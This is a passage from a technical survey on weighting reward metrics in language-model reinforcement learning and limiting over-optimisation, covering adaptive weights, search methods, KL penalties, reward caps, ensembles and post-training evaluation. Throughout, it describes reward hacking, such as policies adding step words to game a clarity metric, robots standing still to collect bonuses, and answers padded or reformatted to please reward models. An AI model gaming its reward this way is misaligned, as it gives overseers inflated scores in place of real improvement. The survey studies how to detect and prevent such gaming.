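$$I_k = \nabla J_k \cdot \sum_{j} \nabla J_j = \lVert \nabla J_k \rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} \nabla J_k \cdot \nabla J_j ,$$

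where $J_k$ is the average score on metric $k$. They multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta I_k/\mu)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ limits the size of the change, and then rescale the weights to sum to one. A metric gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for accuracy, (1.5, 1) for clarity and (−1, 2) for conciseness. Their sum is (2.5, 4), so the influences are 9, 7.75 and 5.5. With equal starting weights and $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, the new weights are 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. The weight on conciseness falls even though its gradient is as long as accuracy's, because that gradient points in a different direction from the other two.

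Similarly, when Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The table compares their rule with the most accurate of three fixed weightings. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints that no other checkpoint in the run beat on every metric.

| Training algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
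|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO | Gradient rule | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 0.764 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient rule | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Gradient rule | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The GRPO result looks less impressive beside the paper's other experiment, which used a constant learning rate. In that experiment, one fixed weighting reached 0.837 accuracy, 650 tokens and 0.970 clarity, almost exactly what the gradient rule achieved. The experiment also tested a method that multiplies every reward in a training step by the same number. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should almost completely cancel this multiplier, yet answers came out 82 tokens shorter than the baseline with one set of weights and 81 tokens longer with another, which gives an idea of the noise. The gradient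 runs took 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 14 for the multiplier, even though the researchers computed gradients only from the model's middle layers.

Other methods skip the separate gradients and watch the scores. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a 14-billion-parameter AI judge with four rewards, for a correct verdict, useful discussion, efficiency and the right format. Each reward has a target $\rho_k$. If the current average is $\bar R_k$, the update is

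$$w_k \leftarrow \beta w_k + (1-\beta)\,w_k\big[1 + a\,(\rho_k - \bar R_k)\big],$$

with a larger $a$ below the target than above it, and with limits on how far the weight can move. For example, with a weight of 0.25, a target of 0.9, an average of 0.5, $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the new weight is 0.255. Repeated updates shift weight from format, which the model learned in about 50 steps, to the rewards that were still below target.

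*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each metric by its standard deviation divided by its mean. If a share $p$ of answers satisfy a yes-or-no metric, this ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 0.33 when $p$ is 0.9 and 9.9 when $p$ is 0.01. A metric that 1% of answers satisfy therefore gets about 30 times the weight of one that 90% satisfy, whether the task is hard or the metric is broken.

*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises the weights of metrics that are improving reliably, which is nearly the opposite of what *JudgePanel* does. *DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tried both principles, with one version that favours the weakest metrics and another that favours the most improved. The next table compares each method against fixed weights, on tests outside the reward or on new examples.

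| What raises a metric's weight | Test | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being below target | RewardBench | 89.74 | 91.33 |
| Being below target | RM-Bench | 84.98 | 87.54 |
| Spread relative to mean | Tool calling, 1.5B model | 32.55 | 33.53 |
| Spread relative to mean | Tool calling, 3B model | 36.27 | 36.35 |
| Reliable improvement | Seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.46 | 50.03 |
| Reliable improvement | Seven benchmarks, Qwen3-8B | 62.17 | 63.69 |
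| Being weakest | Cited answers, ASQA | 46.11 | 47.11 |
| Being weakest | Cited answers, ELI5 | 32.58 | 31.65 |
| Most improvement | Cited answers, ASQA | 46.11 | 47.56 |
| Most improvement | Cited answers, ELI5 | 32.58 | 32.62 |

Most of the gains are between 0 and 2.5 points. Zhi et al. also changed how much each type of training prompt counted, so the weights may not account for all of their gain. He et al. also tested a gradient-based weighting. With GRPO, this weighting raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.55% to 33.41% in the smaller model but lowered it from 36.27% to 35.60% in the larger one. Opposite principles produce similar gains, which suggests that moving weight off metrics the policy already does well on matters more than the exact rule.

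These methods balance the metrics but cannot detect a wrong one. Lu and colleagues' clarity metric checks for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". A policy that only added those words would earn the same reward as one that reasoned more clearly, and the weights would respond in the same way. Giving more weight to improving metrics can make this worse, because a metric that the policy has learned to exploit often rises quickly and steadily. If metrics below target get more weight, one that good answers cannot satisfy keeps gaining weight until it reaches the limit. With an independent outer target, by contrast, the chain rule lowers a metric's weight when pursuing that metric makes the target worse.

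Some methods look like two-level optimisation but lack this protection, which depends on what the outer step optimises. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training a network that chooses the weights. Its outer step freezes the policy and trains the network to match reference weights that the method constructs during training.

### Evolution and gradients compared

There is little direct evidence on whether evolution or gradient descent finds the better combiner. Sorg and colleagues compared their learned rewards with unchanged ones, and Zheng and colleagues compared theirs with the original reward and a constant bonus. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba compared four evolutionary algorithms with one another. None of these researchers tuned the same combiner by both methods, so the choice rests mainly on how the methods work.

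Gradients have a greater advantage over evolutionary search when there are many settings to learn. One backward pass gives the derivative for every setting, which let Zheng and colleagues train a whole network to produce rewards. An evolutionary search must find useful directions by trial and error, and CMA-ES also maintains a matrix with $n^2$ entries for $n$ settings. But a combiner with four metrics has only three free weights, so the advantage there is small.

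Evolution can use almost any outer target, including one that can be measured only on a finished policy, such as how many users return after a month. Differentiating through training requires scores for individual answers at nearly every update, and those scores must be precise enough to show the effect of a tiny change in the combiner. Evolution compares full training runs, which give a change time to produce a large difference, though random variation between runs can still hide it. Full runs also capture benefits that appear late in training, which truncated gradients miss.

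Discrete choices are also hard to learn by gradient. Moving a hard gate's threshold slightly usually changes no rewards in a finite set of answers, so the derivative is zero. The developer can replace the gate with a sigmoid that opens gradually, or use evolution to try different thresholds and formulas. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* instead trains a model to propose reward programs, making proposals more likely if the resulting policies do well on validation data. The gradient updates the proposing model, but every proposal still needs a full training run.

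Gradient training usually takes less total compute than evolution, but evolution makes better use of many machines at once because gradient updates to one combiner must happen in order. Several gradient runs with different seeds can still proceed in parallel.

Gradient methods exploit errors in the outer target just as evolution does, and the danger grows as the combiner becomes more flexible. Sorg and colleagues prove that when their agent does no planning, learning its reward is the same as training its policy directly on the designers' goal. Something similar happened when Zheng and colleagues trained robots on the learned reward alone, because the reward network had learned much of what the original reward measured. The network could also have learned any flaw in the original reward, whereas three weights on fixed metrics can pass on much less.

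Bayesian optimisation, a middle option, fits a statistical model to the results so far, usually one that predicts the score of each untried combiner with a margin of error. The next run tests a combiner with a high predicted score or a wide margin of error. Like evolution, the method needs only the final score of each run, but it uses every past result to choose the next candidate and can allow for noise explicitly. It suits problems where each run takes a lot of computing and the combiner has perhaps up to 10 or 20 settings. Faust and colleagues searched for robot rewards in much this way.

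### The combiner depends on the optimiser

A combiner that works with one training algorithm can fail with another. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, trained simulated walking robots in two ways. One was PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm for which the benchmark's designers had tuned the reward. The other was an evolution strategy, which changed the policy's parameters at random and moved towards the changes that scored well. (Here evolution trained the policy, and the researchers adjusted the combiner by hand.)

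The original reward had six terms, including one for progress towards a destination and a bonus of 1 or 2 points for every step the robot stayed upright. The evolution strategy earned more reward than PPO on four of the five robots, but choosing it on that basis alone would have been a mistake. Most of its robots had found a posture that let them stand still and collect the bonus, while the PPO robots walked.

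Pagliuca and colleagues then designed rewards for the evolution strategy. For three robots, rewarding progress alone was nearly enough. The four-legged robot also needed a bonus for staying upright, but only 0.01, a hundredth of the original. With these rewards the evolution strategy learned to walk, while PPO did much worse than before on every robot except the humanoid. The researchers suspect this is because PPO's policies act partly at random, so they fall over easily and need a reward for staying up before they can learn to walk, whereas the evolved policies are almost deterministic and can learn to walk directly.

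The study covers two algorithms and one family of tasks, but the bird's planning depth also suggests that the best combiner depends on the algorithm and model that will use it. So does Li and colleagues' finding that the same weights worked for one model and failed for a smaller one. A developer should therefore tune the combiner with the algorithm and model that will use it. If that is too expensive and the developer tunes on a smaller model, they should test the best few combiners on the full one.

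### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| No independent outer target | Fixed weights, or adaptive weights if the metrics are trustworthy |
| Outer target needs finished policies, few settings, expensive runs | Bayesian optimisation |
| Outer target needs finished policies, cheap runs, many machines | CMA-ES |
| Several possible formulas or hard gates | Evolution, or a trained proposer |
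| Cheap scores for single answers, many continuous settings | Differentiating through training |
| Benefits that appear late in training | Any search that uses full-length runs |

Suppose a developer wants to set three free weights and one gate threshold. A normal training run takes 100 GPU-hours at $2 each, and a human rating costs $0.50. A search requires ratings of 500 answers from each finished policy. Differentiating through training doubles the cost of a run and requires 64 outer scores at each of 500 updates, or 32,000 scores per run.

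With four settings, the default CMA-ES population is 8, so six generations take 48 runs. The developer might give Bayesian optimisation 30 runs. For the gradient method, the developer might replace the gate with a sigmoid and do five runs with different seeds. Every plan ends with the same check. The developer trains five policies with the chosen method and five with the old combiner, all on new seeds, and rates 500 answers from each. To check the gradient method, the developer replays the recorded sequence of weights, because the final weights may not suit the start of training. The totals below include the check.

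| Method | GPU-hours | Outer scores | Cost with human ratings | Cost with free automatic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 5,800 | 29,000 | $26,100 | $11,600 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 4,000 | 20,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| Differentiating through training | 2,000 | 165,000 | $86,500 | $4,000 |
| Adaptive weights from score statistics | 1,000 | 5,000 | $4,500 | $2,000 |

If people supply the outer target, the gradient method costs almost five times as much as Bayesian optimisation, even though it uses the least computing of the three methods that tune towards that target. If an exact automatic check supplies the target, the gradient method costs half as much as Bayesian optimisation. Adaptive weighting is the cheapest in both cases because it uses the outer target only in the final check. It is a sensible first experiment when the developer already trusts the metrics. If the final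 check shows no improvement over the old combiner, the developer has spent at most $4,500 and can still pay for the Bayesian search.

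## How far to optimise the combined score

As training raises the combined score, the intended property usually improves at first, then levels off and may decline. The developer must decide how far to optimise the score before that happens.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring this turning point with human ratings would be very expensive, because people would have to rate answers at many stages of many runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against each smaller model while tracking both its score and the gold score, which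 they could measure as often as they liked.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ selection samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

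It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ there is a simple formula (strictly an upper bound):

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ makes the initial rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline earlier and steeper. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The table shows best-of-$n$ with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

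| $n$ | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Here, 16 samples achieve 90% of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data helped too. A policy five times as large gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

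Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the reward model fails on unusual answers. Random noise in the reward cannot explain the decline. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, it exaggerates every gain, as in the search for combiners, but true quality keeps rising.

A KL distance that is safe for one algorithm may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve and to over-optimise. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at each distance (*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, 2026). Best-of-$n$ came close to it, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) fell well short. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model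 Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO-style methods also over-optimise, that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning fits them too, and that correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

All these curves measure the gap between a reward and a stand-in for what people want. They do not include any gap between that stand-in and what people actually want.

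### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The improvement in true quality is then at most

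$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once the KL exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is less certain which exact form the peak gain follows than that it grows slowly with $M$.

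Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.69 to the logarithm, and doubling $n$ adds about 0.69 nats to the KL, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can roughly double $n$. The rule doesn't give a starting value for $n$, because nobody knows $p$. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and didn't train a new one.

### What combining reward models changes

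*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with five reward models instead of one. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty on their variance. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human raters often disagree.

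With best-of-$n$ selection, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples. The mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy, since one model's very high score can still raise it. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

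Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models of each size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

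| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the combination rules, and the mean was usually at or near the top. Reward models trained on comparisons also have no natural zero, so when the rule takes the minimum, the lowest score may only reflect which model has the lowest baseline. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps the scores near zero.

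Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors, which the policy learned to exploit. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual consistency. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements.

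Two differences between the studies may explain their different conclusions. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength, which gives the policy more time to find errors that the reward models share.

More recent work supports the more cautious view. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the result approaches that of training on the members' average output, including any bias they share, but they ran no experiments with ensembles. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to compare six rules for picking one of 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The chosen answer was correct on 10.0% of 120 problems with the mean, 10.8% with the minimum and the disagreement penalty each, and 7.5% with the best single reward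 model. None of the differences from the mean was statistically significant. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so this is a poor test of small differences.

### How search magnifies the error of an average

The selection bias that inflates the score of a winning combiner also inflates the score of a winning answer. Let $R$ be the mean of several judges' scores, $q$ the true quality, and $v$ the variance of the error $\bar e = R - q$. Afrin and Shihab prove that if we pick the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, its expected overstatement is

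$$\mathbb{E}[R - q] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

(This leaves out any error common to all answers to the prompt.) The proof assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Then $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\bar e}] \le e^{t^2v/2}$ for any positive $t$. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all $K$ errors, so

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max \bar e]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max \bar e}\big] \le K e^{t^2v/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max \bar e] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}.$$

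The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals the bound. The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest one.

If each judge's error has variance 1, the earlier formula gives $v = 0.68$ for five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 and $v = 0.36$ for five whose errors correlate at 0.2.

| Candidates | One judge, $v = 1$ | Five judges, $v = 0.68$ | Five judges, $v = 0.36$ |
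|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The more diverse panel has the same bound with 64 candidates as the more correlated panel has with only nine.

The bound is cautious, since the average overstatement in 120 simulated settings was never more than 56% of it. Even when the score is overstated, the selected answer may still be much better than average. The larger problem is that the bound holds only if the error distribution stays the same throughout the search. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the judges may make larger errors on the new answers. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantees do not fully cover that case.

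### Penalising distance from the starting model

The most common brake subtracts a multiple of the KL from the reward, so that training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$. The best possible policy for this objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

If the combined score overrates an answer by 0.5, that error multiplies the answer's odds relative to a correctly scored one by $e^{0.5/\lambda}$. The factor is 2.7 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 148 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.05$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true reward, which depends on the same exponential.

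The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not make the reward more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How much the penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces performance depends on how good the reward is. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and final performance fell significantly. When they combined the scores of five reward models by taking the minimum or penalising variance, 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. A few extremely large reward errors can defeat the penalty, because a huge false reward can outweigh it even for an answer far from what the starting model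 would produce.

### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy reward can raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Inside the region, training moves the policy straight in the proxy reward's direction, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a side, it can only move along that side, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

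Suppose a policy divides its answers between evidence, $x$, and polish, $y$, with $x + y \le 1$. The combined score is $x + 2y$, but the intended property is $2x + y$.

| Stage | Evidence | Polish | Combined score | Intended property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reaches the limit | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first the policy can add both. Once the answer is full, more polish means less evidence.

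Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule for a developer who knows only that the true direction lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy. The developer stops training when the direction of movement is more than $90° - \theta$ from the proxy, because some possible true reward would then be falling. In the example, the two rewards are 37° apart, so the threshold is 53°. Movement along the limit is 72° from the combined score, so the rule stops training at the best point.

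In experiments on small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevents the fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average because it must allow for the worst true reward within the angle.

One reader of the accompanying blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, thought the rule would stop too soon to be useful. If a game-playing agent earns points for moving right, its first steps also make it more likely to fall into a pit, so the rule would have to allow for the possibility that falling into the pit is the true goal. Another reader replied that a tight enough limit on the angle excludes such goals. John Wentworth objected that proxies usually fail because they stop tracking the goal in new situations, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers agreed that two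 rewards can look close on ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by the researchers' measure, and conceded that the quantities the rule needs are hard to estimate.

Finding the turning point by experiment is more practical. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reproduced Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training by first training several policies without a KL penalty, comparing the reward with a gold model's score, and using the most conservative turning point as the target. This requires several extra runs, and any run that could safely have gone further misses some improvement.

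### Capping the reward

A cap removes most or all of the incentive to raise an already high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend the sigmoid $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference answer. Its slope is 0.25 when the answer scores the same as the reference and 0.007 when it scores 5 points higher. They trained a small Gemma model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

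| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid relative to a reference | 47.6% |
| One model with the averaged weights of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid relative to a reference | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its upper limit rose with the running mean. A fixed upper limit of 5 did reduce reward hacking. The comparison makes the caps look somewhat better than they are, because the uncapped run's win rate fell during training and an earlier checkpoint would have done better.

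The benefit was smaller with GRPO, as expected, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers beat the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 7 points. Without a cap, the best answer has an advantage of +1.34. The sigmoid squeezes the four rewards into the range 0.982 to 0.999, but the division stretches them out again, and the best answer still has an advantage of +0.91. A hard ceiling of 5 makes the top three answers equal, so training no longer favours the most extreme one.

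A hard cap also gives no reward for real improvement above it. Capping each metric before combining them is safer than capping the total, because a capped total still allows one exploited metric to make up for poor scores on the others.

### Refreshing the metrics

The other brakes leave the metrics as they are. A developer can instead pause training, collect human judgements of the policy's current answers, retrain the learned metrics on them and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the final gold score rises by

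$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

They derived this formula without testing it. It assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances $d$ add up from stage to stage. It implies that four stages would allow four times the peak improvement of one, which is surely too optimistic. Refreshing also doesn't help with ordinary noise in the reward, which affects $\alpha$.

Refreshing the reward need not sacrifice any improvement, but each stage requires new ratings. Changing the reward during training can also make it harder for the policy to settle, a problem that *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes in a method that repeatedly retrains the reward model against the policy. If the new ratings come from AI judges with the same bias as the old ones, refreshing will not remove that bias.

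### Estimating the turning point before training

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula lets a developer try out different penalties without training anything. The developer samples many answers from the starting policy and gives each one a combined score $R_i$ and an independent quality rating $q_i$. The expected quality of the ideal policy under penalty $\lambda$ is approximately

$$\sum_i w_i q_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\lambda}}.$$

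Suppose four answers have combined scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and quality ratings of 2, 5, 7 and 5.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 4.75 |
| 2 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 5.38 |
| 0.5 | 5.23 |
| 0.25 | 5.04 |

Quality peaks at a penalty of about 1, and weaker penalties put too much weight on the overrated fourth answer. In the researchers' tests, a similar estimate of the reward usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but took more when the penalty was weak. That many human ratings would be expensive, so a developer would probably use a reference judge for most of them.

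The sample is unlikely to include exploits that are rare at the start, so the developer should treat the estimated penalty as a starting point and check quality again during training.

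## Testing whether the gain carried over

After training, the developer knows how much the combined score rose. To test whether the answers also improved in the way the developer wanted, they compare the trained policy with the starting policy on measures not used in training.

### The procedure

1. Before training starts, choose the measure of the intended property, the test prompts and the smallest improvement that would count as a success.
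2. Score both policies' answers with a reference judge unrelated to the training metrics.
3. Ask people to compare the two policies' answers on a sample of the prompts, without telling them which policy wrote which answer.
4. Measure some properties that nobody rewarded, such as factual accuracy after training for style, or needless refusals after training for safety.
5. Repeat the comparison on answers of similar length.
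6. Test several checkpoints, and several training runs with different random seeds.

Developers have to choose the measure in advance. Reasonable measures can disagree, so a developer who chooses afterwards can usually find one that improved. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that different human rating protocols and metrics rank the same translation systems differently, since any single score gives more weight to some aspects of quality than to others.

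A judge model from another company can still share errors with the training metrics. In Kohli's tests, the judges with the most similar errors came from different companies. Human judges can have the same problem if they are asked the wrong question. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o, for example, measured much the same approval as the reward did.

Length needs its own check because people and AI judges often favour longer answers. In this invented example, people compare 400 pairs of answers.

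| New answer's length relative to the old one | Pairs | New answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% longer | 250 | 70% |
| Within 10% | 100 | 51% |
| At least 10% shorter | 50 | 44% |
| All pairs | 400 | 62% |

The two policies are about level when their answers are similar in length, although the overall figure looks like a clear improvement. With only 100 pairs of similar length, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the developer needs more pairs. Matching for length can also hide real progress, since some answers are longer because they cover more of the question. The developer should report both figures and read some of the long answers.

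Training with several seeds matters because chance affects whole training runs. Suppose three runs raise the average human rating by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 points. The mean gain is 0.4, but with three runs the 95% margin of error is about 0.66, so the true gain could be zero. Rating more answers from the same runs would barely help if most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs. Six runs with the same spread would reduce the margin to about 0.28.

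### Comparing the two gains

The combined score and the human ratings have different scales. To compare their gains, the developer divides each by its standard deviation among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt:

$$g_R = \frac{\bar R_{\text{after}} - \bar R_{\text{before}}}{s_R}, \qquad g_H = \frac{\bar H_{\text{after}} - \bar H_{\text{before}}}{s_H}.$$

Here $R$ is the combined score and $H$ the human rating. Even if nothing goes wrong, $g_H$ will usually be smaller than $g_R$. Suppose the two correlate at $\rho$ among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, and the relation is a straight line. Answers that score one standard deviation higher on $R$ are then on average only $\rho$ standard deviations better on $H$, so the developer should expect $g_H = \rho\, g_R$. A much smaller gain means that the relation between score and quality weakened during training. (Noise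 in the human ratings reduces $g_H$ and $\rho$ by the same factor, so the comparison stays fair.)

In this invented example, $s_R$ is 0.08, $s_H$ is 1.2 and $\rho$ is 0.5.

| Updates | Combined score | Human rating | $g_R$ | $g_H$ | Expected $g_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 6.1 | – | – | – |
| 200 | 0.68 | 6.6 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 6.7 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 6.4 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

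For the first 200 updates, the gain carries over about as well as the correlation predicts. Between 500 and 1,000 updates, the combined score still rises while the human rating falls, so the policy is over-optimising. A developer who tested only the last checkpoint would see a small real gain and miss the larger one at 500 updates. They should keep the checkpoint at 500 updates and have people rate it again on new prompts, because the highest of several ratings is probably too high partly by luck.

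### Metric interference

Machine translation researchers have studied this problem closely because they have many automatic metrics and regularly collect human ratings. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro et al., 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for tuning a system with one metric and evaluating it with the same metric or a related one. The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric, but this works only if the two metrics don't share errors. Most translation metrics use similar networks trained on similar data.

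In one experiment, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model translate each English text into Chinese 20 times. They then used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the translation that a metric rates as most similar to the others. COMET, BLEURT, CometKiwi and XCOMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

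| Metric used to select | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 38.91 |

Selecting translations with a metric raised that metric's score the most. CometKiwi and XCOMET scores also rose, although neither metric was used for selection, while chrF scores fell. These averages alone don't show whether the translations improved.

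Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at individual translations. They compared selecting with COMET to using a model ten times as large, which should be a real improvement. With the larger model, COMET and chrF usually moved in the same direction. With COMET selection, translations whose chrF score did not change still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. When two ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Selecting with BLEURT also raised COMET scores relative to chrF, though by less, so COMET was inflated even when it was not the metric being optimised.

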